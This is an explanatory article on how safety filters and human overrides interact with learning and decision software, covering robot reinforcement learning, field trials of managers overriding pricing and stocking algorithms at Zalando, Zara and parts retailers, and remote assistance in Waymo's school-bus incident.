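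The team then trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty. Without a filter running, the robot avoided obstacles even when its operator's commands would have sent it into them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high. Under a policy trained without them, the robot clipped its feet on the same steps and stumbled.

The method has more trouble in crowded spaces. Gadipudi and colleagues built their own version for teams of robots. Collisions occurred in at most 4% of episodes with a single robot, but in 23% to 67% with three robots that had momentum. With four obstacles, the method reached few of its goals. They suggest that the penalty discourages robots from approaching anything, even though every route through a crowd passes close to something. The original might have done better, since this version came from a rival team and used a different learning algorithm.

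### Copying the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues propose *distillation*, which trains the policy to copy the filter's actions. The software generates situations in which robots are close to and moving towards an obstacle, a wall or one another, then runs the filter on each one to get the action the policy should learn. No robot has to enter these situations, so training stays free of collisions.

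The team combined distillation with *implicit Q-learning*, which learns only from executed actions and avoids estimating values for actions missing from the data. The table shows results without a filter. They trained the policies with three robots and also tested them with 16, without retraining.

| Training behind the filter | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
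|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions removed most of the collisions among three robots, but it didn't help with 16 because the training data contained no crowds that large. Distillation reduced collisions in both cases, but some robots waited instead of reaching their goals. Even with the filter, robots reached only about 95% of their goals in these scenes.

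Across all the training layouts, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when each robot sensed only its surroundings. Only 300 of those episodes used the hardest layout with robots that had momentum, so the true collision rate there could still be up to about 1%. In the two hardest layouts, a version that could see the whole arena collided in 7% to 8% of episodes because it cut corners through narrow gaps. In a test with small drones and no filter, all the drones reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

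For robots whose velocity the policy sets directly, the team also proves that small errors do not build up. Suppose the filter lets a robot approach the edge of a safety margin at a speed of at most ε times its distance from that edge. If the policy never exceeds this limit by more than ν, the robot can go at most ν/ε past the edge. With ε at 2 per second and ν at 0.1 metres per second, that is 5 centimetres. For robots with momentum, the team relies on measurements, because the corresponding bound allows an overshoot that can use up most of the margin.

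### Leaving the filter on

An agent's reliance on a safety filter is less of a problem if the filter stays on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under standard conditions, an agent trained and deployed behind the same filter converges to the best policy that the safety rules allow. The proof requires a filter that prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the agent as little as possible.

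*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes the same approach and says that using one filter throughout is "critical". The policy trains on the results of the filter's corrections and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones.

Real filters may not meet the conditions of the proof. *FAITH* (2026) uses a learned filter, which only approximates the ideal one, so its safety result does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe. An engineer might also weaken the filter later because the robot has a good record.

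### When the experts' constraints may be wrong

Experts also use constraints to speed up learning by ruling out actions that they expect to be poor. The experts may have the right idea but the wrong details. For example, they may be right that people like variety in film recommendations, but wrong about whether a system should show three genres in every five films or two in every ten.

Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (2022), let experts supply several versions. Their method, CSRL, trains a separate learner under each set of constraints and can include one with no constraints. For each episode, it picks the learner with the highest value of

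**average return + c√(ln h / n)**

where h is the number of episodes so far, n is the number of times that learner has run, and c is a constant. The second term favours learners that have had few chances. Suppose c is 1 and, after 100 episodes, one learner has averaged 0.6 over 80 runs and another 0.5 over 20. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so CSRL runs the second one. It shares the resulting data with all the learners.

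CSRL also removes constraints that seem to be limiting performance. It drops a learner once that learner's estimates have stopped changing and another learner has a higher average return, but only if a less restricted learner remains that allows everything the dropped one allowed. Removing a learner therefore never rules out a good policy that was previously available.

Mu and colleagues tested CSRL in four simulations. The table shows the number of episodes each other method needed to come within 10% or 3% of the best return observed, divided by the number CSRL needed. The last column shows an earlier method that, like CSRL, chooses among learners but never removes any.

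| Task | Sets of constraints | No constraints, within 10% | No constraints, within 3% | Earlier method, within 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing algebra problems for students | 13 | Over 20 | Over 20 | 4.5 |
| Recommending films | 12 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Choosing HIV treatments | 7 | 5.5 | 15.3 | Over 20 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The algebra task offered 51 possible problems at each step, so ruling some out saved a lot of exploration. But a single wrong constraint could do lasting harm. When the team enforced only the strictest set of constraints in that task, the agent learned quickly but settled at a much lower return than the best available.

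In the HIV task, every set of constraints ruled out the best policy, but CSRL learned much faster than the unconstrained agent. The constraints came from good treatment policies for other groups of patients, so they may have helped CSRL collect useful data early on, before it dropped them.

This kind of search could help with a problem like BCOOLER's, where nobody knew which of the 83 limits were wasteful. But CSRL learns by running each option repeatedly, which takes much longer in a cooling plant than in a simulator.

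CSRL is also unsuitable for safety rules, because it evaluates a constraint only by its effect on the reward. Mu and colleagues distinguish their constraints from those used for safety. In the worked example, the agent would earn 6 per job under a rule against the fast action, compared with 10 if nobody intervened. If the agent could also learn without the rule, CSRL would eventually drop the rule, even if the fast action was dangerous.

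## Managers who override pricing and stocking algorithms

Researchers can experiment with CSRL's constraints because a poor film recommendation hurts nobody. Firms can experiment with pricing overrides too, since a wrong price costs money but rarely injures anyone. In several trials, retailers have ignored some of their managers' overrides at random, which provides the comparison group that nobody had for BCOOLER's limits.

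The largest trials described here took place at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two of them.

### How Zalando sets a price

*Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024) describes software that sets discounts for about 900,000 products in 25 countries. Every product starts at full price. After a while, the software begins to set a discount of between 0% and 70%, which it recalculates each week. A learned forecaster predicts how many units of each product will sell in each country at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then picks the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a set of constraints. Each country has targets for revenue, profit and the average discount.

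Some of the constraints are guardrails, such as a cap on how much a price can change from week to week. Most products sell only a few units and fashions change quickly, so the forecaster has little data on many combinations of product and price. Without guardrails, the optimizer would tend to pick extreme discounts whose profits the forecaster overestimates, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

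Category managers then review the prices and can override them. Each manager follows one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may know about a trend that doesn't yet show in the sales data. The average product category contains about 39,000 products, so managers override only the prices they think they can improve. A pricing manager in each country approves the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and checks only that the overall discount level suits the country's targets.

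Category managers can only lower a price, and they set the same discount in every country. Suppose the software has chosen a 10% discount for a jacket in Sweden and 40% in Spain. If a manager decides the jacket needs a 40% discount, the price in Spain stays the same, but the discount in Sweden rises by 30 percentage points, whether or not customers there needed a larger one.

These overrides replace the optimiser's output, so it can't adjust the other prices until its next run. At the time of the study, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. If a manager does nothing, the software's price takes effect. In other businesses, including some hotels, the software only recommends a price and a person has to set it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that both arrangements are common.

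### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

For the first trial, Zalando picked overrides that it expected to do badly, so that blocking them would carry little risk. It used the forecaster to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's price, ranked the overrides by the difference, and included only the worse half.

That left 32,897 products in 12 countries. Because a product can have a different price in each country, the team counted each combination of product and country as a separate article, which made 124,923 articles. They randomly assigned groups of similar articles either to keep the managers' discounts or to lose them. Keeping similar articles together reduced the risk that customers would switch from a dress on one side of the trial to a nearly identical one on the other. For 15 days, the team dropped some of the managers' discount overrides without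 their knowledge.

The team then used difference-in-differences, comparing how much each group had changed since the two weeks before the trial. Blocking the overrides cut the number of items sold by 65% and revenue by 60%, but raised profit by 237%. Huelden and colleagues report that prices rose by 30%, but the difference they measured, 0.305 in the natural logarithm of price, converts to about 36%.

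Prices also varied more between countries once the overrides were blocked. Uniform discounts may therefore have caused some of the lost profit, although the trial doesn't show how much.

### Blocking every override

The second trial covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, regardless of its predicted quality. The team separately analyzed the products for which managers had proposed a discount that was approved. The table shows how blocking the overrides affected those products, with the first trial for comparison. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the change in profit, calculated from the published standard errors.

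| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit | 95% interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: worse half of the ranking | +36% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second trial: all | +15% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second trial: worse half | +15% | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second trial: better half | +15% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking all the overrides had no statistically significant effect on profit, because the ranking had mixed two kinds of override. The better half of the overrides had been profitable, and blocking them cut profit on those articles by about a third. The managers' discounts were about equally deep in both halves, so the size of the price cuts doesn't explain the difference.

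Neither revenue nor profit changed significantly across the whole range, including the many articles nobody had overridden, and average prices fell very slightly. Huelden and colleagues believe the software lowered other prices to keep the overall level in balance, so blocking an override on one article may have affected articles that no manager had touched.

The ranking uses only the forecaster's predictions, so it leaves out the model error that an override might avoid. The predictions can still be useful on average. At Zalando, they separated a group of mostly good overrides from one with worse results, though a manager can't use them to determine whether a particular discount is wise.

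### How far to trust the profit figures

A rise of 237% sounds enormous, but a percentage depends on its base. Huelden and colleagues calculate it as

**change in profit ÷ |profit the articles would have made with the overrides|**

The vertical bars remove the sign of the base, so the percentage doesn't show whether the base was a profit or a loss. When the team split the first trial's articles into two halves by predicted quality, one half had a positive base and the other a negative one, but they don't say which. If the half with the worse predictions was losing money, as seems likely, then the published ratios imply that the articles as a whole were too, and blocking the overrides would have turned every €100 of loss into about €137 of profit. If the other half was losing money, blocking them would have turned every €100 of profit into about €337. Either way, the percentage looks large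 because the base was small compared with the change.

The second trial did not reproduce the large gain. Its worse half contained the same kind of override as the whole first trial, but blocking those overrides raised profit by only 11%, which could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample made the effect hard to detect. That could explain why a modest gain wasn't statistically significant, but not why it fell so far below the first trial's 237%, because the confidence interval's upper limit is 30%. The trials covered different countries and used different profit bases, and the first had much deeper discounts, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. It would still be unwise to expect a gain near 237% from a permanent filter.

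For the second trial, the team also published a simpler comparison that ignores results from before the trial. It estimates that blocking all the overrides cut profit on the affected articles by 30%, which is borderline statistically significant. However, the articles in the blocked group were already earning about 22% less before the trial, possibly by chance. The simpler comparison includes that gap in the effect of blocking, so the 13% estimate is probably more accurate.

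Two weeks may also be too short to judge a clearance discount. Suppose a shop has 100 coats that cost €40 each. The manager's price of €38 sells them all within two weeks, for a loss of €200. The software's price of €50 sells 35, for a profit of €350, so blocking the override seems to gain €550. But 65 coats are still unsold. If they eventually sell for €45 each, the software's price was even better than it looked. If they sell for €25 each at the end of the season, they lose €975, which turns the software's €350 profit into a €625 loss, compared with €200 at the manager's price. The manager's price was better if the remaining coats sell for less than about €31.50 each.

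Huelden and colleagues don't report what happened to the unsold stock, which matters at Zalando because category managers told the researchers that they often discount products to correct overstocking. Longer trials would show what happens to this stock, though a firm may be reluctant to block its managers' overrides for a whole season.

Three of the four authors worked for Zalando, and the study is a discussion paper. The mixed results make it less likely that the authors were simply promoting the firm's software. The published tables also include the inconvenient figures, including the simpler estimate. The profits are confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much money was at stake.

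### Breaking the guardrails on purpose

Huelden and colleagues think the best overrides work by breaking the software's guardrails. Suppose a jacket has a 20% discount, and a guardrail lets the software add at most 10 percentage points a week. The forecaster predicts a profit of €100 at a 30% discount and €120 at 45%, but the guardrail limits the optimiser to 30%. A category manager who has noticed that the style is going out of fashion chooses 45%, which also has the higher predicted profit.

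The override in this example raises the predicted value because the manager can choose a plan that the planner isn't allowed to use. The guardrail exists because a forecast at an unusual discount might be wrong, and the manager's knowledge provides a second, partly independent reason to believe the forecast. Huelden and colleagues therefore suggest that software should provide a safe price within guardrails and people should selectively go beyond them, using a prediction to check their choice.

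The trials didn't test this explanation directly. The published results don't include how many of the profitable overrides broke a guardrail, or whether those raised profits more than the ones that didn't. If they did, the guardrails may have been too tight, as some of BCOOLER's limits were. Zalando could test this by relaxing a guardrail for a random set of products, without involving managers. If profits rose by as much as they do under the profitable overrides, the managers' knowledge was adding little.

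A filter could also change how managers behave. The managers in the first trial didn't know anyone was blocking their discounts. If a permanent system kept rejecting their discounts, some might stop proposing them, including good ones that the forecaster underrates. Others might learn which discounts the filter accepts. Zalando's evidence for the ranking comes from overrides by managers who weren't trying to get past the filter.

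The filter would also tend to reject the overrides that correct the forecaster's biggest mistakes. If a manager knows that a celebrity is about to wear a certain dress, the forecaster will predict a poor margin at the manager's price because it lacks that information. Ranking works well when most bad overrides come from carelessness or uniform pricing, but less well when the main problem is forecasting errors.

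### Buyers who kept products on the shelf

New products are hard to forecast because they have no sales history. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose software flagged poorly selling products for removal from individual stores. The company's buyers could veto a removal.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the trial, which a professor there helped run. The software forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. Buyers vetoed more than half of its choices. For 12 months, the retailer followed the vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

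The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for parts still new to the market. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline, and the software did better on those.

The researchers attribute the gain to buyers having sources of information that the software lacks. While a car is under warranty, repairs usually go through dealers, who get parts directly from the manufacturers. The manufacturers therefore see early which parts fail, and buyers told the researchers that they often talk to manufacturers. The trial doesn't prove that these conversations caused the gain, but the pattern fits the value formula. Model error is probably largest for products with no history, so an informed person can avoid more of it there.

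The year-long trial also avoids most of the doubt about timing in the Zalando case. Buyers who kept a slow-selling product had 12 months to be proved right, and for older products they usually weren't.

Another study of a car parts retailer, described in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, analyzed past decisions instead of running a trial. In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations. The researchers judged that managers made the right decision 53% of the time, failed to correct a poor recommendation about 10% of the time, and probably shouldn't have overridden the software in 38% of cases. These shares total about 100%, so they seem to describe the same set of decisions. If so, roughly four in five overrides were mistakes.

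The study nevertheless found that managers improved decisions about new products and products with volatile demand. They were also slightly more likely to override the algorithm for these products, with the odds of an override 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one. This difference is small compared with the gap in results that Kesavan and Kushwaha found, so managers may know where their judgement is useful and still override far too often elsewhere.

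### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

Managers can also correct the forecast and leave the stocking decision to the software. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested this at a spare parts chain. Merchants reviewed the forecasts, and an inventory algorithm calculated stock levels from the adjusted figures. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm ran without human input.

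The trial covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Its web appendix works out how good an adjustment has to be before it makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

**var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)**

The adjustment η adds its own variance, so it helps only if it tends to offset the error ε strongly enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η).

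Suppose a forecast is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, with equal probability, and a merchant adjusts it by 10. If the merchant picks the right direction, the error disappears, but otherwise it doubles to 20. Measured by average squared error, which gives large errors more weight, the merchant has to be right three times in four to do as well as the original forecast. With an adjustment of 5 units, being right five times in eight is enough. A merchant with real but modest knowledge can therefore make the forecast worse by adjusting it too much.

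In the trial, the merchants' adjustments met this condition by a wide margin. Kesavan and colleagues report that the adjustments added a variance of about 2,361, but the covariance was −2,065. Because the covariance counts twice, the variance of the error fell by about 1,768.

The gains varied widely between products. The average squared error fell by about 60% for new products but hardly changed for established ones. The tenth of products that had earned the most gross margin in the previous year accounted for 66% of the total profit gain, and the top fifth accounted for 97%. In three of the lower tenths, the adjustments appeared to reduce profit, although the evidence for one of these was weak. Merchants still adjusted 79% of the established products with low margins, compared with 82% of those with high margins.

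The figures imply that if merchants had adjusted only the top 30% of products by margin, the firm would have made about 7% more from the adjustments, with far less work. But the researchers found this cut-off in the same data they used to estimate its benefit, so the 7% is probably an overestimate (the winner's curse).

Better forecasts didn't always mean more profit. Adjustments helped profits more for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones, but they didn't improve accuracy significantly more. One likely reason is that a forecast error affects profit only if it changes what a store stocks. Correcting a forecast from 40 units to 45 may not change what the store stocks, while correcting one from 0 to 1 may lead it to stock an expensive part that a customer soon needs.

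The two experiments had opposite overall results, with a loss of 5.77% when buyers vetoed the software's decisions and a gain of 4.92% when merchants adjusted its inputs. There is good reason to expect correcting inputs to work better, since the algorithm can adjust the rest of the plan to a corrected forecast, much as it can with a pin. But the two results don't establish that people should always correct inputs, because the experiments also differed in the software, the task and the choices open to the managers. In the first, managers could only keep a product that the software had selected for removal. A fair test would randomly give the same merchants one kind of override or the other.

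### Why managers deviate

If so many overrides lose money, managers must have some other reason for making them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines unusually detailed records of seven clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. Software recommended price cuts, and each country's manager made the final decision.

Zara's pricing software forecast demand and looked for the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations. In the winter sale of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed them 61% of the time, and managers of franchises only 46% of the time. The median recommended cut was zero, meaning no change in price, while managers' median cut was about 20%.

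Before the software arrived, managers divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales, and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. This rule of thumb clears the shelves but doesn't necessarily maximise revenue. For example, a shop with 100 tops earns €1,600 if it sells 80 of them at €20, but only €1,500 if it sells all 100 at €15.

Managers seem to have kept following the old rule. For each extra week that the stock was expected to last, the probability of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points in the countries with Zara's own stores and by 1 point in the franchises. The software's screen also still showed managers the stock figures from their old reports.

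Managers also had hundreds of prices to set each week. They could reduce the work by cutting the price of one group of products to match another's, because Zara's rules then required the two groups to keep the same price for the rest of the sale. Prices also couldn't go back up. Each of these overrides therefore left the software fewer options when it looked for the best prices in every later week.

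As their workload grew, managers of Zara's own stores became more likely to override the software, by 2.6 percentage points for each additional price to set in a product group, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest, but did not test, that the managers of Zara's own stores may have felt more pressure to prove themselves in front of their colleagues because they all worked at headquarters.

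Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added a score comparing revenue from the sale with the value of the initial stock at regular prices, but this had no significant effect. In 2012 it also showed the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by more than 9 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores, apparently because they now had something to compare the score with.

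Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The franchise managers who had followed the software least improved the most, by 15 points, while those who had followed it most fell by 5. Some of that may be regression to the mean, in which people with an unusually high or low result tend to move towards the average next time. The rise in the overall average is harder to explain that way.

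Managers who follow the software don't necessarily make the right decision. Revenue scores also improved between 2010 and 2013, but many other things could have changed in those three years. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more achieved less revenue, but this is a correlation, and managers in countries with weak sales may have had more reason to cut prices. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the recommendations were good, but nobody has published a trial of Zara's individual overrides like the ones at Zalando.

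Managers at other firms had different reasons for overriding the software. At Zalando, some said in interviews that they distrusted it because they couldn't see how it set prices. At the car parts retailer in FM magazine's article, independent store owners pressured managers because they wanted to spend less on stock and suspected the software was a sales ploy. Managers' overrides reduced stock 37% of the time for independent stores, but only 7% of the time for company stores. The reductions at independent stores made decisions worse, since those stores often went without parts that would probably have sold.

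Some deviations look more like inconsistency. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a summary of a field experiment on automatic stock orders, reports that store managers constantly put off orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it hadn't. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, a field experiment at an aluminium retailer, each salesperson received price recommendations from a model of their own past pricing. The model had less information about the customer than the salesperson, but showing salespeople its prices still increased profits. The model's main advantage was that it applied the salesperson's own policy the same way every day.

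### When overrides become training data

An override can also affect prices long after it ends. When a manager rejects a recommended price, the decision changes the demand that the algorithm observes and learns from, and so changes its later recommendations. *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), the consultancy CRA's summary of a paper by Cohen, Chen and colleagues, describes this effect.

Managers' price overrides can bias a forecaster's estimates even if it records every price correctly. Suppose managers give a 40% discount only to coats that they know are going out of fashion. Those coats sell 50 a week, the same as fashionable coats with a 10% discount. A forecaster that has no data on fashion will estimate that the extra discount had no effect on sales. The optimiser will then set prices too high for the next unfashionable coat, which gives managers another reason to override it.

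BCOOLER's developers had a related problem with data from the old controller. Zalando's main forecaster learns from past prices and sales without distinguishing causation from correlation, although Huelden and colleagues mention recent work there to change that. Randomly blocking some overrides could help. If managers propose the same discount for a group of similar coats and only a random subset receives it, the difference in sales shows the discount's effect, regardless of what the managers knew about fashion.

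## Self-driving cars: remote answers and built-in rules

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty, driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. Its software sent a question about the bus to a remote assistance agent in Michigan. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

The details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate. The bus was standing on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three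 passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth passenger vehicle passed the bus before the agent replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the car followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The order of events suggests that the agent's answer changed what the car did, and so was an override. This is not certain, because Waymo cars had already driven past other school buses after first stopping for them, and Waymo had attributed that behaviour to its software. The NTSB's account was still preliminary on 7 September 2026, and it has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to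 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### How remote assistance works

Waymo's agents wait for a car to send them a question. They don't watch over a group of cars and step in when they see trouble, which would be closer to the role that Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out for human overseers. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says that when a question arrives, agents see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected around it. They can also rewind the video to see what led up to the question.

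An answer can change the car's plan in several ways. If traffic cones are arranged oddly, the agent can say which lane they close, which removes that lane from the car's options. The agent can also request a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, draw a proposed path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car and a truck meet on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but an agent guides the car to make enough room for the truck.

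Waymo says its software stays in control throughout and can reject a remote agent's suggestion, which would make the suggestion a hint rather than a pinned decision. This account comes from a set of letters that Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other companies sent to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The company also says it checks in every software release that the cars refuse unsafe paths.

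About 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. They answer in seconds on average, and the software settles the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. About half the agents work in the Philippines, but only a team in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions. Agents need a separate certificate for each type of question. If they make a mistake, they lose that certificate immediately and must retrain to get it back.

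In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and confirmed that it followed industry guidelines. Waymo's description of the audit covers training, daily practice and whether the work counts as assistance or remote driving, but doesn't include how often agents answer wrongly.

### An answer the car could not easily check

Every company that wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey gave some assurance that its vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. His office's report on the letters, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt these assurances. The doubt is reasonable, although the incident doesn't show that Waymo's check on suggested paths failed.

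Checking a path is different from checking a fact. If an agent draws a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the software had requested. The road past the bus was apparently clear, since the car got through without a crash, so a check for collisions alone would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might enter the road, which is why the law requires drivers to wait even when the road is empty.

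Waymo has not published how its software uses such an answer. The software could treat the answer as settled, which would pin one of the planner's beliefs, or it could weigh the answer as evidence against what the cameras show.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. The agent replies "No". The probability that the signals are active after all is

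**(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16**

So even with a very reliable agent, there is about a one in six chance that children are crossing under active signals. The car should wait if passing an active bus is more than about five and a half times as bad as waiting needlessly behind an inactive one, and passing is surely far worse than that. A planner that treats the agent's "No" as certain sets the chance to zero and passes the bus.

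If the software's initial estimate had been 10% instead, the same answer would have lowered it to about 0.2%. The right response to a "No" therefore depends on the software's estimate when it sent the question, and nobody outside the investigation knows what that estimate was in Austin.

Markey's staff also raise the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. Neither looks likely to be the main explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the unlicensed staff that the report criticises work in the Philippines. Waymo puts the median one-way delay for its American centres at about 150 milliseconds, much shorter than the seconds an agent takes to look and reply. The car was also stationary, in front of a bus that several other vehicles had already passed. An unusually bad connection remains possible, and the NTSB has not published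 what the agent saw.

### Other school buses, other causes

The January incident was one of a long series, and the others may have had different causes. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its first investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus. According to the regulator's description, quoted in School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*, the car drove around the bus, passing its crossing arm near children who were getting off, then its stop arm. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. The Georgia case may have involved no human answer, and a car that never properly stops is a different failure from one that stops, sends a question and receives a wrong answer.

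Waymo found a software fault that, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), contributed to incidents in which a car slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, on CarComplaints, reports that the affected versions were released from 20 August 2025 onward and before the 5 November release. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a formal recall with NHTSA on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. For a driverless fleet, a recall like this is a software update, so no car has to go to a garage.

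The violations continued, and by late November Austin's school district had documented 19. Five of them happened in November, after an earlier update that was supposed to solve the problem. In one case a car stopped briefly, then started moving again while a pupil was crossing the street. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations. The Austin incidents on January 12 and 14 came after the recall.

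In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether Waymo's recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA states that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. The query will also try to identify the causes of these later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

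Neither side's evidence shows how well the fix worked. The later incidents prove that it did not end the problem. Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the cars may still have improved, because the faulty releases were on the road for only about three months and the later period may have been longer and included more miles. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo cars met a stopped school bus in each.

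Waymo's reply has a similar weakness because a citation requires somebody to catch the violation. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching. Part of the time since March also falls in the summer, when schools are closed.

Comparisons with human drivers are just as uncertain. Waymo said in December 2025 that its update had made the cars better than people at handling school buses. Koopman estimates that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than people's, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. People break this law too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in January.

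What Waymo should repair depends on the cause. If a car drives on because its software misread the bus, the software needs better recognition. If it drives on because a person misread the bus, Waymo could improve the agents' screens or training, or make the software less likely to accept the answer. A single incident may need both kinds of repair, because software that read the bus correctly and with confidence might not have needed an agent's answer.

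### What the companies keep private

Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff step in and how often their input changes a vehicle's plan. All seven declined to give a figure. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the software resolves most of them without help. That second argument supports publishing the other number Markey requested, the share of requests in which a human answer changes the plan.

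| Company | What remote staff can do | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
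| Waymo | Answer questions, choose a lane or propose a path | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Worst case of 333 ms |

Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

Markey's staff write at length about the delays, which matter more for remote driving than for answering questions. A steering command that arrives a third of a second late can cause a crash, whereas a late answer about traffic cones does no harm if the vehicle is stationary or driving safely on its own and checks the scene again before it moves.

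The frequency of human answers would be more useful. Suppose one trip in ten leads to an answer that the car uses, and one answer in a thousand is wrong. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so its cars would act on about 40 wrong answers a week. If only one trip in a thousand led to an answer, they would act on fewer than one a week. Both answer rates are invented, but both are consistent with the public record.

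Companies have released a few partial figures. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that the cars have improved at one task, but not whether the total number of remote interactions has fallen. Waymo reported to California's utilities regulator on a power cut in San Francisco that left traffic signals dark. Its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. The filing covers a single emergency, and some of the cars that drove on by themselves may first have received an answer from a person.

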